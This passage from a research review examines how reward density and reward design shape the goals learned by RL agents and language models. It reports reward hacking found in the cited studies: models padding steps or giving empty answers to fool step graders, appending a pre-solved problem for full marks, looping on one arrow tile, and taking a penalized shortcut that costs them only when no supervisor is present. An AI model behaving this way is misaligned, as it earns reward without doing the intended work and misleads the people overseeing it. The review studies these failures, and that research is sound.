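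Marklund and colleagues prove that when each clip shows a single step and people's choices depend on where that step leads, this method learns the value of each state and treats that value as reward. In the three-state example, the learner then stays at the instrumental goal even if M is only slightly above 1, provided ε is small. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value. Van Roy describes one remedy, which is to score each clip by its rewards plus the value of the state it ends in, and to learn rewards and values separately.

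Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a reward fitted to people's choices climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make this likely. The learner can't return often to high-reward states, and it can easily stay in, or return to, states that are valuable only for what they lead to. They also imagine an AI therapist that earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient would earn it no more reward, so the therapist would earn the most reward by repeating the easy exercise forever.

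The proof covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect few real rewards to fit their definition of a mixture exactly. A language model that answers one question cannot stay in any state for long, so it resembles the example less than an agent that collects rewards for intermediate successes over many rounds of work. In all these cases the learner does what it is rewarded for, and the mistake is in the reward. Goal misgeneralization is different because it can occur even when the reward is correct.

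### Narrow targets and late rewards

Shaping theorems describe the best policy but not how long a learner takes to find it. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, studied learning time in a model simple enough to solve on paper. They distinguish two kinds of sparsity. Reward is spatially sparse if few actions earn much, and temporally sparse if it comes only after a long series of actions.

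In their model, an agent chooses a series of velocities and ends up wherever these take it. It earns reward for finishing close to a target, minus a small penalty for effort. Shrinking the target increases spatial sparsity, and dividing the journey into more steps increases temporal sparsity. If the agent starts by aiming far from the target, the learning time is roughly:

learning time = constant × e^(d²/2) ÷ d²

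Here d is the distance between the target and the point the agent first aims for, in units of the target's effective size, which includes the spread of the agent's random exploration. Compared with an agent that starts at a distance of 4, one that starts at 5 takes about 58 times as long to learn, and one that starts at 6 takes almost 10,000 times as long. The agent learns only from attempts that land near the target by chance, and these become rare very quickly as the distance grows. Learning time also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the agent has to aim, but not with the number of steps in the journey.

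Rewarding only the end has a milder effect. The agent first learns to reach the target and straightens its route later. Once it is close, errors in its endpoint shrink at a rate of a + g, where g is the strength of the target reward and a is the strength of the effort penalty. Irregularities in the route shrink at a rate of only a. If a is 0.1 and g is 0.9, by the time the endpoint error has fallen to 37 per cent of its starting size, the irregularities are still at 90 per cent of theirs.

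In these equations, a is zero if there is no penalty for effort, so the route never straightens. The agent reliably reaches the target but keeps the irregularities in its initial route, because the final reward is the same for every route. This resembles Uesato and colleagues' finding that a model trained only on final answers made more faulty steps on the way to correct answers.

Vastola and Rajan also found ways to avoid the exponential slowdown. If the agent explores widely when it is far from the target and less as it gets closer, learning time grows with the cube of the starting distance. Increasing that distance from 4 to 6 then multiplies learning time by about 3.4 instead of 10,000. This ideal schedule depends on the distance and direction of the target, which a real learner doesn't know. But the agent can achieve something similar by itself when the target varies a lot between episodes,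 because its errors then vary too and some of them land on the target by chance.

The model probably understates how much late reward hinders learning. It follows the average of a very large number of episodes, which removes the noise that makes credit assignment hard in a long task. The agent's moves don't affect what it sees next, and each step has its own parameters, whereas a language model uses the same network for every token. The result about narrow targets carries over more easily, since a language model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question it never answers correctly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero could already solve some competition problems before reinforcement learning began, so many of its attempts earned reward from the start.

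### Why density is a poor measure of difficulty

Researchers often treat the density of a reward as a measure of how hard a task is. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, define density precisely and show that it can mislead. A transition is a move from one state to another by a particular action, and the base reward is what most transitions pay, usually zero:

reward density = transitions that pay more than the base reward ÷ all transitions

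The paper's first example is a small map with 101 transitions, three of which lead to the goal and give a reward. The reward density is 3 ÷ 101, or 0.0297. Blocking four unrewarded transitions raises it to 3 ÷ 97, or 0.0309. A learner that moved at random for 200,000 steps reached the goal less often after this change, although the higher density should mean a slightly easier task, because the blocked transitions had been useful ways through the map.

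Molinghen and Lenaerts argue that the position of the rewards matters more than their density. In one of their games, several agents have to cross coloured laser beams to reach an exit, but crossing earns no reward. Each agent can block a beam of its own colour so that the others can pass. Two methods designed to find and use subgoals did no better there than a simpler one. In another version, a potential-based bonus for each agent's first crossing of each beam made learning much faster. When the researchers delayed the bonus by one to four steps, the agents learned less well as the delay grew, although the density of reward was the same. Delay therefore impaired learning more for these agents than for the agent in Vastola and Rajan's model, perhaps because these agents had to learn from noisy individual episodes.

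What a reward is given for can matter more than how often it is given. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained networks to find and remember an invisible path. A wrong step sent the agent back to the start, so it had to remember where it had gone wrong. They trained each kind of network ten times with each of four rewards. The table gives the average success rates for two kinds of network, GRU and RetNet, which store memories in different ways.

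| Reward | GRU | RetNet |
|---|---|---|
| For reaching the end only | 14% | 16% |
| Also for progress along the path | 31% | 75% |
| Also for re-entering known squares | 3% | 7% |
| For reaching the end, minus a small charge for each wrong step | 0% | 0% |

The second and third rewards were equally dense, but one helped the networks learn what to remember and the other hindered them. Malegaonkar and colleagues therefore replace density with two properties. A reward has structural sparsity if it doesn't train the memory that the task requires. It has potential sparsity if it makes useful exploration look like a bad choice when the agent has to choose, as the penalty for wrong steps did.

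### Best policies and the goals learners acquire

The last two rewards in the table did not change the best policy, which was still to find the path and follow it. Yet under the penalty for wrong steps, all six kinds of network ended training with no successes. When Malegaonkar and colleagues added a bonus for exploring, RetNet's success rate rose to about 55 per cent. A network may therefore fail to learn the best policy even when a reward has been proven to leave that policy unchanged.

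Even a network that learns a best policy may have acquired a proxy goal that earns just as much as the intended one. If the door is the only red thing in the building in every training episode, "go to the door" and "go to the red thing" both earn 10. Refunded bonuses add the same amount to both, so the totals stay equal. Vastola and Rajan's calculation gives the time an agent needs to reach a target, and both goals lead to the same target. So none of these results predicts which goal the network will pursue.

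Dense reward could still influence which goal a network acquires, because it affects what the network learns first. Wiewiora's equivalence implies that a simple learner with a refunded bonus on the lever acts like one that initially estimates being at the lever to be worth 1. It is drawn to the lever early in training, before it has found the door. A learner with a separate estimate for each state can correct this completely with enough practice. The theorems here don't establish whether a neural network would keep some of its early attraction to the lever, or whether it would head for the lever in a new building where the door lies the other way.

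## Experiments with small trained agents

Researchers have tested for proxy goals mostly in small neural networks that play simple video games. Others have compared sparse and dense reward in such networks, but measured the networks' performance, not which goals they pursued.

### A coin at the end of every level

Langosco and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration of goal misgeneralization in agents trained by reward, using a game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin, which ends the episode. It gets no points for anything else, so the reward is sparse. The reward is also correct, since the agent gets it only for doing what the designers wanted. The agent trained on 100,000 levels, and in every one the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

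The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, because it had learned to move right. The coin still affected its behavior somewhat, since the agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

Placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it, and randomising more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues found that putting the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was also enough. In both experiments, the agents still earned a single reward at the end of an episode. So sparse reward alone does not produce the proxy, and the trainers could remove it without making the reward denser.

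The game's reward was sparse, but the agent also learned from a denser signal, produced by a part of it called the critic. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, much like the values in prediction-error theory. Another part, the actor, chooses the moves and learns from the critic's estimates. Langosco and colleagues found that these estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no clear difference to them. When they let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept going through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value being at the wall. GRPO has no critic, so a language model trained that way cannot pick up a proxy from one.

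### A maze agent with mixed goals

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to navigate mazes. One agent was always rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Nothing in the reward favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network or the training method.

In another maze, the agent was a mouse looking for cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the mouse learned to go to the corner. The researchers also trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner. These agents still relied on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

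Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of these agents, trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right five-by-five block of squares. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, which is the accuracy of always predicting "cheese". Predictions based on three distances were right 82.4 per cent of the time. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close to the agent or to the corner.

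The agent's choices therefore depended on the situation, and in some mazes it went to neither the cheese nor the corner. In one maze from the researchers' earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the agent came within three squares of the cheese and then left for the corner. The researchers conclude in the post that even a combination of the two goals would be too simple a description.

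Mini and colleagues also found that, at one stage of the network's processing, 11 of 128 groups of internal values tracked the location of the cheese. Replacing these values with ones from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the mouse's most likely move in 40 per cent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the replacement values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. The researchers could often make the mouse walk to a spot with no cheese by changing one of 32,768 values, though this worked better in some parts of the maze than in others.

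So the network used information about where the cheese was, even though it didn't always go there. This may be because heading for the top right and taking the cheese once it was close would have worked well in every training maze. An agent can learn such a mixture even if neither part would earn full reward alone.

### Proxies under frequent reward

If sparse reward were the main cause of proxies, agents with frequent reward should avoid them. Shah and colleagues describe several that did not.

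In one game, the agent gets a point for each apple it collects and loses a point when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn nothing but destroy monsters on contact. The researchers trained one agent in 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always around. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and got fewer apples than an agent trained in 200-step episodes. An agent trained in 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

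This is a rare case where changing the timing of training changed the goal an agent acquired. But longer episodes both extended the period over which the agent could earn reward and let it experience a world without monsters. Shah and colleagues attribute the improvement to the experience without monsters.

In another of their games, each chopped tree earned a reward, and trees grew back more slowly when fewer were left. The agent learned to chop as fast as it could and usually destroyed the forest. Because it was still learning, it eventually corrected this, but only after a long period with almost no reward.

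The researchers had designed these games to produce proxies, but they also found one they hadn't planned. It appeared in an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changed from episode to episode. The agent got a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and could observe both. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order and might disappear partway through. Following the partner earned no reward in itself, but it was an easy way to learn the order.

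After training, the researchers gave the agent a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it despite repeated penalties and did far worse than an agent moving at random. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the paper that introduced the agent, reports that the agent even repeated a wrong route after its partner had gone. Training was over, so the penalties could no longer change the network. The agent could still have used them to judge its partner, but it had never needed to do this in training because its partners had always been right.

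The agent in the sphere game got feedback at every sphere, while the CoinRun agent got a single reward at the end, and both learned a proxy goal. The two games differ in too many other ways to show whether the density of reward made a proxy more or less likely.

### How rare the revealing levels can be

Langosco and colleagues' 2 per cent figure raises the question of how often training must separate the true goal from the proxy. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested this in three simple maze games in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. The two goals conflicted in as few as one in 100,000 training levels and as many as one in ten. The table shows roughly what share of conflicting levels agents needed to learn the true goal under ordinary training, which draws levels at random.

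| Game | True goal | Proxy | Share of conflicting levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

The first two games both give one point for reaching the cheese, but one needed about ten times as many conflicting levels as the other. The particular proxy can therefore matter a great deal even when the reward is equally sparse.

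Rare conflicts between the goals have little effect on training because they hardly change the average score. Suppose the best possible score in every level is 1, and the goals conflict in 1 per cent of levels. An agent that always pursues the proxy goal, and scores 0 when the goals conflict, still averages 0.99. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best average could end with this agent.

The remedy is to choose training levels by regret, which is the best possible score in a level minus the agent's score. In the example, regret is 0 in ordinary levels and 1 in conflicting ones. An adversary, a program that searches for levels with high regret, would pick the conflicting levels, and the agent's average score would drop from 0.99 to 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent that comes close to minimising its worst-case regret also comes close to the best possible score on any mix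 of the available levels, so the idealised method rules out serious goal misgeneralization.

Practical versions recovered much of this. Some replayed levels where the agent had high regret, and others also made small edits to those levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them produced agents that pursued the cheese when only 1 per cent of levels had a conflict. The most advanced version worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 had a conflict. However, it used the exact best score for each level, which a trainer usually doesn't know.

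When the adversary had to estimate the best score from the agent's past attempts, the version that edited levels did worse in Keys and Chests than ordinary training. Conflicting levels in this game have few chests, so the agent rarely got a high score in them by chance. The adversary therefore underestimated how much better the agent could do and failed to pick those levels. This means a method designed to find a proxy goal can miss it when the agent rarely succeeds. The methods also need a correct reward in the conflicting levels. They cannot replay such levels if there are none, although edits can sometimes create them.

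### Experiments that vary density

Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, varied reward density directly. They took their idea partly from toddlers, who explore freely before they pursue particular goals. They also drew on the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments, in which rats that first explored a maze without food later did better than rats that had found food there from the start.

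The researchers compared sparse reward, given only for reaching a goal, with dense reward, which added a potential-based reward for getting closer to the goal. The added reward doesn't change which policy is best. Some agents had one kind of reward throughout, while others switched from sparse to dense or from dense to sparse after about a twelfth, a sixth or a quarter of training. The tasks included landing a spacecraft, controlling a robot arm and finding objects in three-dimensional mazes. For the agents that switched, the table gives the best average score among the three switching times. Each task has its own scoring scale.

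| Task | Sparse only | Dense only | Sparse, then dense | Dense, then sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 142.5 | 139.7 | 168.9 | 142.4 |
| Cart and pole | 0.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 1.6 |
| Robot arm | 0 | 64.2 | 94.2 | 0 |
| Cross maze, first goal | 64.9 | 67.3 | 81.9 | 64.0 |
| Playroom maze | 17.5 | 18.9 | 25.8 | 17.6 |

Starting with sparse reward gave the best score in every task, but that score was the best of three switching times, while dense reward alone had only one version. This favours starting with sparse reward in the comparison. Some results also varied widely between runs. With a different switching time, the average for the lunar lander fell to 63.4, with a spread of 160.6.

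Park and colleagues argue that switching from sparse to dense rewards leads a network to a wider minimum. A minimum is a setting of the network's weights with lower training error than nearby settings. It is wide if small changes to the weights barely increase the error, and many researchers associate wide minima with better performance in new situations. Park and colleagues measured width by calculating how much the error grew after a small change to the weights.

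Their figures support this only weakly. In the lunar lander task, the increase was 7.5 for the best sparse-to-dense agents and 8.7 for those with dense reward alone, a difference well within the spread between runs. For the robot arm, the agents that switched from dense to sparse reward had wider minima than those that switched the other way, but they scored zero, so an agent with a wide minimum can evidently have learned nothing useful.

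Some of the tests used new surroundings. One maze had unfamiliar wall textures, and another had the goal in a new location. The second test closely resembles moving the coin in CoinRun. But the scores measure only how well the agents reached the new location, and don't distinguish agents that got lost from agents that went to one of the old goals.

Learners don't always need to start with sparse reward to perform well in new conditions. *SA-VLA* (2026) found that dense reward made robot-control models learn faster and more steadily, and that the benefit extended to tests without further training. In *Wonder Wins Ways* (2025), by contrast, agents trained with dense reward did worse when tested in a setting with sparse reward.

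Dense rewards also give designers more chances to make mistakes. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, used a game with food in one corner of a grid and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A designer can reward the agent only for those steps, or assign a separate reward to each combination of hunger and thirst.

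The researchers compared 5,196 such rewards and found that a reward that worked well with one training setting often worked badly with another. The rankings of the rewards at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. The researchers call this overfitting because the reward suits one way of training instead of the task in general.

The researchers then asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to design a reward. Nearly all added extra rewards, although the agents could learn from the sparse one. The researchers could check the designs of 22 participants for overfitting. Of these participants, 15 submitted a reward that did clearly worse than another reward they had tried, when used with at least one standard training method. Of all participants, 53 per cent submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for some positions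 of the food and water.

One participant gave the agent 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and took away points whenever it was thirsty. The best policy under this reward was to stay at the water and keep drinking. As in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, the designer rewarded a means as if it were an end. Most participants ranked the situations by how good they seemed, and few considered how the rewards would add up over time. Booth and colleagues calculated which policy each reward favoured and how well agents scored, but did not test what trained agents pursued in new situations.

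### The missing experiment

Langosco, Shah, Abdel Sadek and their colleagues measured agents' goals without varying the density of reward on its own, and Park and colleagues, who did vary density, measured performance instead. The missing experiment would train agents in the same game, with the same proxy, and change only the density of reward. The nearest equivalent used a language model. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found little difference in cheating between rewarding the model for each test its program passed and rewarding it only for passing them all.

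An experiment in CoinRun could compare agents rewarded only with 10 points for taking the coin with agents that also get a potential-based reward for moving closer to it. Both groups would train until they were equally good at the ordinary levels, because a less practiced agent might miss a moved coin through lack of skill. The researchers would then move the coin and count how often each group took it, ran past it or got stuck.

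Experimenters would have to make the reward denser without revealing the true goal. They could do this by rewarding agents for getting closer to the coin, which is almost the same as moving right as long as the coin is at the far right. Scattering extra coins through the levels would not work, because it would also teach the agents that coins can be anywhere.

If the coin never moved in training, however, both groups might run past it nearly every time in the test, which would hide any effect of density. A more sensitive test would randomise the coin's position in a small share of training levels and measure how large that share must be for each group to learn to go to the coin. Dense reward could raise or lower the share needed. In levels with a moved coin, it would penalise the agent for running past, so the agent could learn more from each one. In the other levels, it would reward nearly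 every step to the right, so the agent might form a habit of running right before it had seen many moved coins.

Keys and Chests would allow a similar test without any extra reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent there with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. They suggest that it may have learned to pursue keys partly because collecting them is a less sparse goal than opening chests. But each chest takes one key, so if the agent used all its keys in training, it collected keys sooner than it received rewards, but no more often.

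To test this, researchers could reward one group of agents for each chest as it opens and give another group the same total reward at the end of the episode. That would change the delay as well as the density. But if agents pursue keys because keys come sooner than the reward, the group rewarded at the end should collect more keys it cannot use.

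## Experiments with step-by-step and final-answer reward in language models

Several teams have trained language models on the same task with sparse reward and with dense reward. Nearly all measured how often the model succeeded, but only a few tested what goal its behaviour served when the task changed or when the rewarded result differed from the intended one.

### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

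Plain GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it has no delay gradient like the one in animals. DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens on average for a hard competition problem, according to Zhang, and the first token gets the same advantage as the last.

A discount factor below 1 can add a delay gradient, and so can a critic like the one in the CoinRun agent. A language model's critic passes credit back from token to token through its own estimates, so credit for the earliest tokens depends on the longest chain of estimates. In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) consider critics unreliable for agents that use tools, because reward is rare, every tool result changes the situation, and a failed attempt can still contain useful actions.

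Unlike a rat meeting a lever for the first time, a language model brings concepts and ways of pursuing many goals from pre-training. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) gave models random scores for their answers to 100 maths questions. Qwen2.5-Math, a model with a strong background in maths, got better at maths. A version of another model, OLMo 3, fell from 86 to about 32 per cent on a test of school maths, while its scores for general knowledge and following instructions changed little. Clay and colleagues attribute these results to random reward strengthening whatever a model already tends to write. This explanation fits OLMo 3 less well, since it had been getting most of the test questions right. But the same reward had opposite effects on two models with different backgrounds, so it is risky to predict a model's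 behaviour from the reward schedule alone.

### How step rewards are made, and how they fail

Many step rewards come from a model that scores each step, like the one Uesato and colleagues trained. The trainer has to combine these scores into one reward, and each way of combining them allows a different shortcut. If the reward is the average score, a model can gain by adding easy steps. For example, adding a trivially true step that scores 1 to two steps that each score 0.5 raises the average from 0.5 to 0.67. If the reward is the lowest score, an extra step can lower the reward but never raise it, so a model can gain by writing fewer steps.

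Both shortcuts occur in practice. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes training in which the average step score made up 40 per cent of the reward and a verdict on the whole solution made up the rest. The number of steps rose steadily along with the reward. Under a different method with no penalty for too few steps, models eventually wrote single-step solutions. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a model began submitting empty or nearly empty answers after about 30 rounds of training because its step grader scored them highly. With another grader, the model took longer to fail, but it eventually wrote one step and stopped.

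Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, measured how far step scores and correctness can diverge. They trained a small model on competition maths problems with a step grader's score as its only reward. The score rose above 0.9, but fewer than 4 per cent of the model's answers were right. They attribute about 43 per cent of the rise in score to changes in style. When the reward was one grader's score for the last step, the model wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning. When the reward was a second grader's lowest step score, the model wrote very short answers that avoided mistakes by containing almost nothing. A model this small probably could not have learned to solve many of these problems anyway, so it had little chance to raise its reward by reasoning better.

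Giving a single score for the whole response does not stop a model from exploiting the reward if the score comes from a learned grader. In *ScalePRM*, some models received only a score of this kind, with no rules about format. They learned to attempt the given problem and then add a different problem that was already solved, and the grader gave them full marks. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates final-answer reward as the hardest to exploit because it relies on a known right answer, so the protection comes from checking the answer, not from giving reward only once.

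The densest rewards score every token. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a teacher model scores each token by how likely the teacher would be to write it. The student learns to match the teacher whether or not the teacher is right, so the method fails when the teacher is weak.

A trainer can also split a response's score among its tokens. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *S2T-RLHF* that this can make training unstable when the score predicts what people would prefer. Such scores are noisy, and people judge whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate, not whether a single token is good. Their method first divides the score among sentences, based on how much it changes when each sentence is replaced with alternatives, and then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. They report steadier training and responses that compare well with those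 from other methods.

### Turn credit and padding

For an agent that searches for information, a trainer can reward each turn by how much it improved the agent's prospects. Tao and colleagues estimate these prospects with a frozen copy of the model from before training. After every turn, they calculate how likely this copy would be to write the known right answer, given everything the agent has found so far. They convert this into a gap, which shrinks as the answer becomes easier to predict. The credit for a turn is:

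credit = log(gap before the turn ÷ gap after the turn)

Suppose the gap starts at 8. The agent's first search reduces it to 4, a second search leaves it at 4, and opening a document reduces it to 2. The credits are 0.69, 0 and 0.69, which add up to 1.39, or log(8 ÷ 2), so only the first and last gaps affect the total. If the agent opened a misleading page that doubled the gap and then recovered, it would lose 0.69 and gain it back, so extra turns alone can't raise the total.

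The same cancellation makes potential-based rewards safe, but here the last potential isn't zero, so the total is still higher for attempts that end with the answer easy to predict. An agent could earn this credit and then give a wrong answer, so Tao and colleagues keep the final-answer score as the main part of the reward.

They also gave up some of the protection against padding. A search often produces only a list of links, and the gap shrinks when the agent opens one, so the search would get no credit. They therefore trained with a weighted average of each turn's own credit and that of the next two turns, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. An empty turn just before one that halves the gap then gets about 0.23 instead of 0, so some padding can earn credit. The last three turns also get an extra share of the final-answer score. With the published settings, that score counts 1.32 times as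 much for the last turn as for an early one, which is a mild delay gradient.

The method improved accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long searches through a fixed collection of documents. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 7.2 per cent before training, 30.0 after GRPO and 35.6 with turn credit. A model with 30 billion parameters scored 8.4, 36.4 and 42.6. But finer credit did not always help. GiGRPO, another method for training agents, did worse than plain GRPO with both models, and spreading turn credit over too many later turns reduced the smaller model's score to 28.9. Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run each, and they measured only whether the final answers were right.

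### Comparing sparse and dense reward

Clay and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on one competition problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers satisfy an equation. Before training, the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9 per cent of 128 attempts. Rewarding only the right answer raised this to 10.2 per cent. They then had another model give partial credit for reaching any of five steps in a known solution, with rapidly increasing amounts for later steps. This raised the success rate to 92.2 per cent, and the trained model combined steps into valid solutions that differed from the known one.

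This is close to the best case for dense reward, since the researchers wrote the partial credits for this one problem. Clay and colleagues also tested a second version of the model, which they had first trained to avoid the right answer. It never solved the problem under either reward, though its average reward rose to about 0.6 with partial credit. The researchers interpret this as partial relearning, but it also means that a model can earn rewards for the steps without ever reaching the right answer.

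In a simpler task, models had to produce a particular film quotation. Qwen3-1.7B did so 0.5 per cent of the time before training and 10 per cent after training that rewarded only exact matches. A graded score, based on how many changes would turn the model's text into the quotation, raised this to nearly 50 per cent. The graded score still came only once, at the end of each attempt, so it changed how often attempts were rewarded but not how soon. A model that had already practised the quotation did worse with the graded score than with the exact-match reward, probably because a close copy scored almost as high as an exact one.

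Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, found that a richer reward can reduce accuracy. Four copies of Qwen3-4B trained on school maths problems, each with a different reward scheme. The first received a reward for correct answers, plus a small bonus for format. The second received a continuous score that combined closeness to the right number with other qualities, such as how predictable the text was, how long the reasoning was and whether it contained words that mark steps. The other two, the hybrids, switched gradually between these rewards in opposite directions. The first copy got 40 per cent of the test problems right, the second 28 per cent and each hybrid 33 per cent.

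The abstract still recommends hybrid rewards for their speed and stability, but the continuous reward was the most stable and gave the worst accuracy. The copy trained on it quickly maximised easy parts of the score, such as predictable text, and made little progress on correctness. Each reward had only one training run and 100 test problems, so a difference of 12 points could be due to chance.

In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model with 8 billion parameters on sparse reward, then used its token-by-token scores as dense reward for a student with 1.7 billion. The student scored 79.3 per cent on a set of maths problems, compared with 75.9 per cent for an identical student trained directly with GRPO. On a harder set, the scores were 25.2 and 19.8 per cent. When the teacher had not first been trained on reward, the student did worse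 than with direct GRPO, so the density of the reward does not explain the improvement by itself.

| Study | Task | Sparse reward | Denser reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay and colleagues | One competition problem | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Clay and colleagues | Exact film quotation | 10.0% | Nearly 50% |
| Tao and colleagues, smaller model | Long document searches | 30.0% | 35.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | Maths problems | 75.9% | 79.3% |
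| Sahoo | School maths problems | 40% | 28% |

Denser reward helped most where full success was rare and the extra reward closely tracked progress towards it. It did worst where much of the extra reward was for how an answer looked. All five comparisons measured success on the training task or similar ones, so they can't show whether a model had acquired a proxy goal.

### Finer credit and reward hacking

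Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the trainers intended. Finer credit might reduce it by separating the steps that exploit the reward from those that do the task. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, using language models that play small grid games presented as text. Each game has an observed score, which serves as the reward, and some also have a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted.

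In a game called Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, but it earns reward for each arrow tile it crosses in the right direction. The reward is dense, and the agent keeps it even if it then steps back. After training, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters stepped on and off a single arrow, reaching an observed score of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. A much larger model that completed laps without any training in the game had an observed score of 24 and a hidden score of 48. Stepping on and off one arrow therefore earned almost as much reward as completing laps.

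In another game, a short route to the exit crosses a penalty tile. The tile lowers the observed score only when a supervisor is present, but it always lowers the hidden score. The models learned to take the short route, and at 14 billion parameters their observed score reached about 40 while their hidden score reached about 25. Before training, the models had scored poorly on both measures, with no such gap.

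Çağatan and Zhao then replaced GRPO with a method that compares actions taken from the same position in different attempts, so that each step gets its own credit. The models still took the short route. They had not tried the safe one, so the method had no successful step to credit. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed this result but didn't prevent it.

The same thing happened in a game where the reward was correct. The agent had to cross an island to reach a goal. It lost 1 point for every step, and stepping into the water ended the game. Smaller models learned to head for the water, because they lost fewer points by ending the game early than by wandering without finding the goal. Credit for each step made no difference here either.

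These experiments come closer to measuring goals than the accuracy comparisons, because the hidden score measures whether the behaviour served the intended result. But the prompts didn't state the aim of the game, so the models could infer it only from the map and the reward. When the researchers told one untrained model that the aim of Boat Race was to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 scored by the model that had worked out the aim by itself.

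### Replacing the task as a test for habit

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a devaluation test for language models. The researchers make an agent's old result undesirable by changing its task. They take a moment from a recorded attempt and replace the task description with one that makes the recorded next action wrong, keeping everything else the same, including the history of earlier actions. For example, an agent is on a product page, and the recorded action is to select blue. If the new task asks for red, an agent that still selects blue has persisted with the old action.

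They built 458 such cases in three text environments: household chores (ALFWorld), school science experiments (ScienceWorld) and a simulated online shop (WebShop). In each case they checked that an agent could still complete the new task from that point. They trained Qwen3-4B in each environment with GRPO for 200 updates, and collected five responses to every case before and after training. They also trained separate copies for 800 updates to imitate recorded actions. The table shows how often the model chose the outdated action.

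| Environment | Before training | After reward training | After imitation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 1.4% | 12.6% | 21.1% |
| Science experiments | 0.5% | 2.6% | 10.2% |
| Online shop | 10.0% | 34.8% | 8.6% |

Reward training made the model persist more in all three environments. Across seven models, imitation training also increased persistence in 20 of 21 combinations of model and environment.

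Liu and colleagues suggest an explanation, which they developed for imitation but which would apply to reward too. During training, an agent can usually tell from its surroundings which action the task requires. An agent that has picked up a book and walked to a shelf can choose the right action by checking the task or by doing what usually comes next. Both methods earn the same reward, just as picking option A earns full marks when the answer is always A. Consistent with this explanation, the network's attention, which determines how much it draws on each part of the text, shifted during training from the task description to the current surroundings.

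Like Urcelay and Jonkman's rats, an agent might repeat an old action out of habit or because it never took in the new task. An experiment by Liu and colleagues makes the second explanation less likely for imitation training. They trained a model on examples that restated the task before every action, and it still repeated the old action. In one case, it wrote that two phones should go in the safe and then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

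The evidence on reward training is more limited. It comes from one fairly small model, and the test measures only the next action, even though an agent in the shop could still correct the colour before buying. Liu and colleagues also counted responses with no readable action as not persisting, so a model that merely learned to answer in the right format would seem to persist more. Format alone is a poor explanation for the imitation training results, because persistence kept rising long after the first 20 updates. But the table's figures for reward training start from the untrained model, so format could account for part of that increase. Unlike a rat, the agent also has a history of actions in front of it, which gives it some reason to continue the old task.

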